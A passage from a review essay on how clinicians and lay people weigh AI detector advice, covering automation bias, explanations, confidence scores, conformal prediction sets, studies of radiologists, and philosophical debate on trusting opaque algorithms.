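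Ignoring the overlap can even lead a radiologist to change an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI reports 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's score as independent evidence will raise the estimate, because 30% is above the 10% base rate. But if the AI usually gives much higher scores to shadows that turn out to be disease, 30% is a reason to lower it. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI reported 20–60%, although they should have lowered them.

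Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap should do, and then looked at what the AI had actually done.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

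The three effects almost cancel when each is weighted by its share of the readings, which is why the AI made so little difference on average. This is also why Agarwal and colleagues would give most cases to either the AI or the radiologist alone.

The experiment couldn't cover signs that only a machine can detect, because a panel of radiologists set the correct answers. For such signs, the AI's reading would overlap very little with the radiologist's, so it would be nearly correct to treat the two as independent. The main danger would be automation neglect. A radiologist who sees nothing at the marked spot may count that against the alarm, even though they couldn't see the sign if it were there.

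### A rival model, and who gains most

The log-odds model implies that advice should change people's estimates most when they are unsure. Doubling the odds takes a probability from 50% to 67%, but from 2% to only about 4%. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found the reverse in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They asked 377 Americans to estimate from photographs the probability that strangers were over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 judgements, people revised most when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. They revised less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed a confident belief.

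A different model predicted these changes better. In this model, people find the nearest belief that fits the AI's verdict and move part of the way towards it. Suppose the verdict is that a stranger is "more likely over 21". Someone who thought the chance was 2% would have to move to 50% to fit the verdict, so even part of the way is a large change. Someone who thought it was 70% has no need to move, because that belief already fits.

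The participants were not experts, and they saw a verdict instead of a probability, so radiologists may behave differently. Still, if radiologists also move far from confident beliefs, that would help explain why the AI harmed those who had been sure that nothing was there. The weight of 0.26 is best read as an average for one experiment.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same 227 radiologists' answers, using 15 findings instead of the two main ones. Across these findings, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, perhaps because they knew better when to doubt themselves. A typical difference in this match was associated with a gain of only about half a percentage point,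 and the association was not statistically significant in some subgroups.

### Lung-clot alarms in a working hospital

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied how radiologists used a detector in everyday practice. Their records cover 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists at an American hospital system. The hospitals introduced the detector between 2019 and 2022, and 62,915 of the scans were taken after it arrived. When it reported a clot, it displayed an orange alert with an image of the suspicious spot.

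Radiologists rejected about 30% of the alarms in the first year, but only about 12% by the second. They may have learned from later results that the alarms were usually right, or they may have checked the alarms less carefully. The detector's interface also improved during the study, and the group of radiologists changed.

Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the alarms to accepting nearly all of them. Female radiologists rejected 12% and male radiologists 18%, while years of experience made no clear difference. Some of the extreme rates are probably due to chance, because the median radiologist saw only about seven alarms a year, having read about five of these scans a month with alarms on roughly one in ten.

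The study has no independent reference standard, so it cannot show who was right. Radiologists rejected 30 of every 100 alarms in the first year and only 12 later. If 88 of every 100 alarms are true, this fall would be progress, because the first-year radiologists dismissed at least 18 real clots and the later decisions could be perfect. If only 70 are true, the first-year decisions could have been perfect, and radiologists who reject only 12 are accepting at least 18 false alarms, possibly because of automation bias.

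Radiologists can also agree with a detector often without relying on it. In the study, they agreed with 97% of the detector's all-clears but only 84% of its alarms, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret as a greater readiness to accept all-clears. But suppose a radiologist never looks at the detector's output. The radiologist and the detector each find 90% of clots and correctly clear 98% of the other scans, and their mistakes are unrelated. If 10% of patients have a clot, the radiologist will agree with 97% of the detector's all-clears and 75% of its alarms. Most of that gap arises because clots are uncommon.

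Later scans settle few of the disagreements between radiologist and detector. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot and the detector had not, both found no clot in 54% of the second scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the detector arrived and 10.3% after, and patients' death rates were roughly unchanged. The detector may have had little effect on diagnoses, or the extra clots it found may have roughly equalled the false diagnoses it prevented.

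### Keeping the first answer

Discounting a correct machine can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Kahn and colleagues tested how people respond to such advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The figures below come from the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants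 could check the advice against the picture.

| Share of trials | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right, participant did not switch | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| AI was wrong, participant switched to its answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the first row probably includes many people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The cadets' figures come from 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier trials in which they received AI advice, whether or not they disagreed with it.

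Cadets' accuracy in practice rounds, which had no time limit, allows a rough correction. They were right 77% of the time. If they did as well in the experiment, about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections were simple agreement, leaving about 30 real ones, not many more than the 20 times they accepted wrong advice. But cadets would have had only about 60 chances to reject right advice and about 200 to accept wrong advice, so they would have rejected right advice about half the time and accepted wrong advice about a tenth of the time.

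Some participants received advice from a human analyst instead of an AI, and neither cadets nor the public switched answers significantly more often for one than for the other. Apparent algorithm aversion may partly be a general reluctance to abandon a first answer, as the hotel-review experiment also suggested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

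### Results across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

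*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination of human and AI beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was more accurate, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. People could have matched the more accurate AI by always following it, so overruling it did more harm than good in those experiments.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people and AI worked together on decisions, but gains when they created something, such as a text. It also notes that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone.

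In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as chatbots. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, is the closer guide to detectors.

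These averages don't show that a hospital should let a detector decide alone. In many experiments the person and the machine have the same information, but a doctor often knows things the detector does not. That is why the clinical history improved radiologists' judgements.

### Why some studies find overtrust and others undertrust

Whether a person appears to trust a machine too little or too much depends largely on how often the machine is right when they disagree. Someone might switch to the machine's answer in 30% of disagreements, regardless of who is right. If the machine is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, this person will reject right advice 56 times and accept wrong advice 6 times, and a researcher would probably report undertrust. If the machine is right in only 20, the same person will reject right advice 14 times and accept wrong advice 24 times, and the researcher would probably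 report overtrust.

Researchers who study automation bias often plant errors in the tool's output, which gives people many chances to follow bad advice. Dietvorst and Agarwal and their colleagues used algorithms that outperformed most of their participants, so most of the serious mistakes participants could make involved ignoring good advice.

People's behaviour also varies with what they have seen the machine do. The mammography experiment opened with ten correct suggestions to build trust, while Dietvorst's participants watched the model make mistakes before they chose. In the lung-clot study, radiologists rejected the detector's results less often as they gained experience with it.

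Skill matters too. The least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were the most easily misled, and they had the most reason to think the machine was more accurate than they were. Timing may also contribute, because the cadets had committed to an answer before they saw any advice. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because most of Agarwal's radiologists saw the AI's prediction together with the X-ray and still gave the prediction too little weight.

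The advice also took different forms. In the mammography experiment, the supposed AI gave a rating on the same scale the radiologists were using, so they could copy it. Agarwal's radiologists received a probability, which they had to combine with their own opinion. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

Simply urging people to trust a machine more can therefore help or harm. If the machine was right in 80 of 100 disagreements, the person who switches in 30% of them would correct 16 more mistakes and make 4 new ones by switching in 50%. If it was right in only 20, they would correct 4 more and make 16 new ones. To do better in both situations, they would need some way to tell when the machine was likely to be right.

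## Do explanations and confidence scores help people tell good alarms from bad ones?

Designers have tried to help people judge when a detector is right by showing what it responded to, showing how sure it is, or changing when they show its output or what people learn afterwards. A good aid makes people more willing to follow right advice and to reject wrong advice. Many studies report only whether accuracy rose, but as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, accuracy can rise just because an aid makes people follow a mostly right machine more often, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

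### Heat maps and highlighted words

For an image, designers can provide a heat map like those made for the COVID-19 detectors. For a text, they highlight the words that most influenced the tool's output, and for a table of facts, they list the most influential facts.

In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues showed half of the participants such highlights along with the advice. These participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for those who saw only the advice. They resisted wrong advice 69.5% of the time, compared with 71.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow advice more often, because that would also have made them follow more wrong advice. But the evidence that highlights increased switching to right advice was borderline, and participants who saw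 them got only 56% of the reviews right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found less sign that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed the AI whether it was right or wrong.

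Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the car's photographs and from its specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them changed neither rate. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the conclusions matched. Both conclusions came from the same model, but people seem to have counted them as independent opinions, much as Agarwal's radiologists did with the AI's reading and their own.

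Explanations have had mixed results with clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, covers 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

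*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) gives a more favourable example, in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. But that study combined the two into one score, which can rise simply because people agree with the AI more often.

Expertise may offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which lay people who saw explanations had more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

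Experts can still miss a model's bias when its explanation reveals it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Deliberately biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, even though some of the heat maps clearly showed the model responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, though the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the heat maps.

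### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld argue that most explanations fail because they describe how the machine reached its answer without showing that the answer is right. People take a match between the highlighted features and their expectations as confirmation, and they often explain away a mismatch.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the machine's answer, for instance by quoting the passage that contained it, and in all five, person and machine together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three of the other 24, but in those three, people benefited just as much from seeing only the machine's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results had been published, which may have influenced how they classified them.

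*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea directly in five maze studies with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

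The highlighted route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small mazes, which they could solve easily anyway. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it made them accept fewer. A route written out in words, such as "left, up, right", did not help, presumably because following it took too much effort. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to check a suggestion by weighing the effort against the benefit.

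Citing sources can make a language model's answers easier to check. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), an earlier experiment found that a language model's explanations made people rely on it more, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

A mark on a scan can work like the highlighted route because it lets a radiologist examine one spot in seconds instead of spending minutes searching the whole scan for a small nodule.

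### Heat maps of invisible signs

A heat map doesn't make an alarm easier to check if nobody can see the sign that triggered it. Suppose REDMOD gives a high score to a pancreas because of a texture that radiologists can't see, and a heat map colours one end of the organ. A radiologist who looks there would see normal tissue whether the alarm was true or false, so looking should not change their estimate of how likely it is to be true.

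Some of the cancers a detector finds will have visible signs. Suppose an expert looking at the marked spot finds something suspicious in 40% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. The expert then finds nothing in 60% of true alarms and 95% of false ones, so finding nothing multiplies the odds of cancer by 60 ÷ 95, or about 0.63. That justifies slightly more doubt, but it is far from enough to dismiss the alarm if the odds were well above the threshold for another test.

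A heat map can sometimes show that an alarm is unreliable, for example by highlighting a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but the Michigan results suggest that busy clinicians often won't notice. Developers can look for such patterns across thousands of cases before anyone uses the detector. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. One of its strong predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest. The model's predictions could become wrong if the hospital's visiting habits changed, even if patients were no sicker or healthier.

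### Confidence scores and error rates

A detector can report a confidence score, or how likely an alarm is to be right, instead of explaining the alarm. The score varies from case to case, unlike a published error rate, which is one figure for all cases.

Confidence scores can help when the machine is more accurate on some cases than others. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a person working alone is right on 70. Someone who knows only these two figures does best by following the machine every time, which gets 80 right. Now suppose the machine is confident about 60 cases and gets 57 of them right, but only 23 of the other 40. If the person would get 70% of either group right, they should follow the machine on the 60 and decide the other 40 alone. They would then get 57 + 28, or 85, right.

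*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested these aids on 272 lay people, who guessed whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked without AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction. A third also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time, and a fourth saw its confidence in each prediction. The last group saw the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy for similar Californians, which the researchers calculated by training a second program to predict the AI's errors.

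Participants did better with any of the three kinds of information about the AI's performance than with none. Confidence scores and accuracy for similar people also helped them tell when to follow the AI, and accuracy for similar people may have been slightly more useful. But the researchers chose the cases so that only half of the AI's errors came with a warning, such as low confidence, while the figures for the other half were misleadingly high. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right, which doctors rarely do.

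A confidence score can help when a detector finds a sign that experts can't see, because they can use the score without seeing the sign. But the score has to be calibrated for the hospital's own patients, and a detector that relies on a shortcut can give wrong answers high confidence scores.

The wording of advice matters too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Both groups became more likely to send the police to African-American and Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged features of the situation. Flags may protect people from bad advice because they influence people less, but then they would also do less to correct people's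 own mistakes.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction turns a detector's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. Developers run the detector on past cases with known answers, see how low its score for the right answer sometimes falls, and use this to set a cutoff for which answers to keep in future cases.

Suppose a detector divides 100% among three answers: tumour, inflammation and normal. The developers want it to report a set of answers that contains the right one 90% of the time. They take 19 past cases and note the score the detector gave the right answer in each. The lowest score is 8% and the second-lowest is 15%. They set the cut-off at 15%, so the set for a new case includes every answer that scores at least 15%.

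| New scan | Tumour | Inflammation | Normal | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 93% | normal |
| B | 30% | 62% | 8% | tumour or inflammation |

The cut-off works because the score for a new case's right answer, once added to the list, is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places, as long as the case comes from the same source. The set leaves out the right answer only if that score falls in the bottom two places, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. The scores don't have to be calibrated. A poor detector will still meet the guarantee, but its sets will often contain all three answers.

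The guarantee is an average over all patients, so if tumours are rare, a detector could meet it by reporting "normal" for everybody. Developers can instead calculate a separate cut-off from past tumour cases alone, so that at least 90% of patients with tumours have "tumour" in their set. This requires enough confirmed tumour cases, and the guarantee can fail if the hospital's tumours are smaller than those in the past cases or its scanners are different.

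*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were shown sets of possible answers that were larger when the model was less sure. People were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. The higher accuracy doesn't by itself show whether people rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice.

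### Judging first

A simple way to stop people copying a machine is to ask for their own answer before they see its output. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this in clinical imaging. People who saw the AI's flags from the start followed them more, whether the flags were right or wrong. This helped when the AI was right, and overall performance differed little between the groups. Among people who saw the flags from the start, 42% of reported findings were real, compared with 39% among people who judged first.

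Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in an earlier experiment that made participants think before they could use the AI, for example by delaying its explanation. Participants rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. They also performed best with the versions of the system that they liked and trusted least.

### Eight radiologists and prostate MRI

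In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight practising radiologists look for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, with biopsy results as the reference standard. The AI reported cancer or no cancer and outlined any suspicious area. The study tested both having the radiologists judge each scan before seeing the AI's answer and giving them feedback.

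In the first study, the radiologists diagnosed 75 patients on their own, then saw the AI's answer for each and could change theirs. At least a month later, they learned how accurate they and the AI had been, separately and together. They then read 100 scans with the AI's answer visible from the start. Fifty of these scans came from the first study, so the fairest comparison uses only those.

| Diagnoses on the 50 shared scans | Accuracy |
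|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% |
| Radiologists who judged first, then saw the AI | 65.7% |
| Radiologists with feedback, who saw the AI at once | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 70.0% |

The AI helped the radiologists, but they would have been more accurate if they had simply copied its answers. Feedback and the new order made them follow the AI somewhat more often but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Because the study changed both at once, it can't show the effect of either alone.

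In the first study, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI 181 times. The AI was right in 109 of these cases, and the radiologists switched to its answer in 29 of them, a relative AI reliance of 27%. The AI was wrong in the other 72, and they kept their own answer in 64 of them, a relative self-reliance of 89%. They were more than twice as likely to switch when the AI was right as when it was wrong (27% against 11%), which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they switched so rarely that they ended up right in only 93 of the disagreements, 16 fewer than if they had always followed the AI.

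Their caution is understandable, since the AI was right on only 69% of the scans in this study. They rated its accuracy at 2.4 out of 5, and one said that people handle poor-quality images better than the AI does.

### Learning from outcomes

A wrong alarm can affect how people interpret a case's outcome, so seeing outcomes may not teach them when to trust a detector. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians treated simulated patients with a drug that worked, after an AI had wrongly labelled some of them as highly sensitive to it. Most physicians gave the mislabelled patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. They did so regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought it was.

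With real detectors, whether people act on an alarm can also determine which outcomes they see. A doctor who dismisses an alarm without ordering a test may never learn that it was right. The feedback a doctor gets is therefore biased unless someone also follows up the dismissed alarms.

### Turning hidden signals into visible features

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by identifying and naming the feature the detector has found. Doctors can then look for it themselves, and other researchers can test whether it predicts disease. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's are one example.

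An example from pathology has more medical use. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network on tissue slides from 3,652 patients to predict who would die of the disease. They then grouped small patches of the slides by appearance and looked for groups linked to a high predicted risk. The group with the strongest link showed clusters of poorly developed tumour cells next to fat, a pattern that pathologists could describe. After seeing examples, people recognised it with an accuracy of 87–95.5%.

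In a follow-up study, *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) asked pathologists to score the feature by eye in other patients. Patients in whom it was widespread tended to die sooner. A pathologist can now check for the feature without the network, although the feature captures only part of what the network uses.

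The feature may also be something people can measure but not see. In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined a model that Prima Mente built to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire reported that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Any suitably equipped laboratory can measure these lengths in new patients and check whether they reflect the disease or something unrelated, such as a difference in how clinics store blood.

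In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters patterns from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that influenced its moves, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then attempted new positions. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. With so few players, it is hard to tell whether they improved by learning the patterns or by getting used to the task.

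This approach won't work for every signal. Gichoya and colleagues could not find a single feature that explained how their models recognised race in X-rays. A detector may combine hundreds of faint differences that are of little use alone. Doctors would then have to rely on the detector's tested error rates.

### How a language model should report a finding

Language models can give reasons, answer questions and describe their uncertainty in words. This makes their findings easier to discuss, but a fluent explanation can persuade people without giving them anything to check. The written reasons may also not be the ones that led to the answer.

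A useful report should state what the model found and where, how likely such a finding is to be true, what evidence supports it, and what would confirm it or rule it out. For example, it might state that the pancreatic duct looks widened in six named images, that 8% of similar alarms at this hospital turned out to be cancer, that a contrast scan would help confirm cancer or rule it out, and that no earlier scan was available for comparison. "Findings concerning for pancreatic cancer" gives a doctor little information. If the model has found only a statistical pattern that nobody can see, the report should state this, because otherwise the doctor may look for a lump, find none, and dismiss the alarm.

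Developers ask for some of this in their published rules. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated, open about their confidence and reasoning, and honest about what they did and didn't do. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, includes honesty and transparency as one of its five main values. Earlier versions of the Spec ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. These documents describe what the companies want, so testing is needed to find out whether the models comply.

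OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on short factual questions and shows how much it matters whether a model will leave a question unanswered.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The o4-mini model answered a slightly larger share of the questions correctly. But when it gave an answer, it was right only 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the other model, so somebody who has to act on the answers would much prefer the other model. OpenAI argues that most tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for saying "I don't know".

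Phan and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence in each answer to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult questions. The models of the time got most answers wrong, usually with high confidence. Newer models answer more questions correctly, which can make their confidence scores look more useful than they are. A model that always reports 90% confidence is badly miscalibrated if it is right 8% of the time and nearly calibrated if it is right 88% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers in either case. Testers should therefore also check whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

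## When expert and machine disagree, who should give way, and who is answerable?

A radiologist who re-examines a flagged scan and sees nothing has some evidence against the alarm. The negative reading multiplies the odds of disease by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, as a detector's negative result does, but using the radiologist's own sensitivity and specificity.

The alarm in the earlier example left a 5.8% chance of pancreatic cancer. Suppose the radiologist finds 39% of such cancers, as radiologists in the REDMOD study did, and correctly clears 95% of healthy people, slightly more than they did. If the radiologist sees nothing, the odds of cancer are multiplied by 0.61 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.64, and the chance falls only to about 3.8%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless scan, another scan is worth doing when the chance is above 2%, so the radiologist should order one despite seeing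 nothing. Seeing nothing would bring the chance below 2% only if the radiologist could find about 70% of these cancers.

When experts are good at a task, their finding nothing is much stronger evidence that an alarm is false. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three detectors checked 3,902 brain scans for bleeding. Reviewers confirmed 176 bleeds, of which the first radiologist had missed at least 24, so that radiologist's sensitivity was at most 86%. If a radiologist with that sensitivity and a specificity of 98% saw no bleed, the odds of there being one would be multiplied by about 0.14. An alarm that had a 50% chance of being right would then have about a one in eight chance.

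### What the calculation assumes

These calculations assume that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. That is, the radiologist is equally likely to see a cancer whether or not the detector flagged it, and equally likely to clear a healthy person whether or not the detector flagged them.

That is rarely quite true. If the detector mostly flags cancers with signs that no person can see, the radiologist might find only 10% of the cancers it flags, and seeing nothing would lower the chance of cancer only from 5.8% to 5.5%. If it mostly flags cancers with plain signs, the radiologist might find 80% of them, and seeing nothing would lower the chance to 1.3%. The radiologist could then reasonably dismiss the alarm.

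For the same reason, a second radiologist who also sees nothing may add little. If the two radiologists' mistakes were unrelated, the second reading would lower the chance of cancer from 3.8% to 2.5%. But if the first saw nothing because the sign is invisible to people, the second will see nothing either. A second opinion did help in the brain-scan study, where the second radiologist found 16 of the 24 bleeds that the first had missed and a detector had flagged.

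That study also found that human readers could often dismiss the false alarms easily. A radiologist who can see what triggered an alarm, such as a harmless calcium deposit, has stronger evidence that the alarm is false than one who sees nothing.

### When the expert knows something the machine does not

Suppose a patient had an operation near the pancreas a few weeks before the scan, and the tissue is still swollen. The detector analyses only the image. If it flags 60% of cancer-free people who have had this operation, instead of the usual 12%, and still flags 73% of those with cancer, an alarm multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.2 instead of 6. At a base rate of 1%, it raises the chance of cancer to about 1.2%. That is below the threshold for another scan, so the doctor should overrule the detector.

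Facts from outside the scan, such as unexplained weight loss, can also support the alarm. A doctor who wants to overrule an alarm about a hard-to-see cancer should look for evidence against it that the detector lacked, and give little weight to the scan's normal appearance.

People may misjudge when to follow an algorithm. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) cites a study by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people followed an algorithm too closely when they had valuable information it lacked, and not closely enough when they didn't. Radiologists also make errors when they combine an AI's reading with their own. Together, these findings are a reason not to leave every disagreement to the expert's instinct.

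### Can a track record justify deference?

The calculations assume that a detector's past accuracy is a good enough reason to act on an output nobody can explain, but philosophers disagree about whether it is.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue for computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence that a process is reliable includes tests against known answers, checks that quirks of the model did not produce its results, its record of success and failure in use, and expert judgement.

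Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can replace such evidence. To learn from a heat map, a doctor has to believe that it correctly shows what the detector did. But the program that drew the map may be just as opaque as the detector, so the doctor needs a reason to trust that program too.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, it should matter more whether a system has proved accurate in careful tests than whether anyone can explain it. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did.

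Critics reply that a doctor needs reasons as well as results. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) compare the situation to a disagreement between two doctors, who can exchange reasons, and one may find that the other overlooked a symptom. A doctor can't exchange reasons with an opaque detector, so can't easily tell whether to treat it as an equal. The doctor may also struggle to justify the decision to the patient.

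Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2022) propose that a doctor who uses an AI as a second opinion can go ahead if the AI agrees, but should ask another human expert if it disagrees.

Kempt and Nagel's rule would have worked well for the brain bleeds, because the second radiologist found two-thirds of the bleeds that a detector had flagged and the first radiologist had missed. But for signs that no person can see, the second expert would usually agree with the first, and both would be wrong whenever the alarm was correct.

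Grote and Berens's comparison identifies a real loss, but only half of the exchange is missing. A doctor who knows what data the detector received can still work out what it missed, such as a recent operation. But the doctor can't find out what they missed themselves, so the detector's opacity does the most harm when the detector is right.

Reliabilism has a weak point, since a tool's track record in one setting may not hold in another. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Someone who understood that the COVID-19 detectors relied partly on letters in the corner of the image could have predicted their poor results at new hospitals. Without that understanding, a hospital has to test a detector again in each new setting.

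Many useful alarms also aren't "right most of the time." In the pancreas example, about 94% of alarms are false. The detector's record therefore justifies believing that a flagged patient has about a 6% risk of cancer, not that the patient has cancer.

Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are trying to be safe. In terms of the threshold rule, they agree about the probability but disagree about the ratio of harms, which the algorithm can't settle.

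In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that other commentators questioned whether reliability can replace transparency.

Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI machines without being able to explain fully how they work. In their view, a doctor justifying a decision to a patient must be able to explain what the result means for the patient's choices. A doctor could say that about six in 100 people with this alarm have cancer, that this falls to about four if the doctor sees nothing on the scan, and that another scan would help to settle it. A patient can weigh that information, though it doesn't answer "Why me?" A patient facing surgery might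 reasonably want more, but the doctor should also want stronger evidence before operating.

### Is reliance or trust the relation that matters?

Some philosophers argue that nobody can genuinely trust a machine, because trust involves expecting goodwill or a sense of obligation from the other party, and a machine has neither. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025), Ferrario tries to avoid this dispute by starting from reliance, which applies to people, tools and tides.

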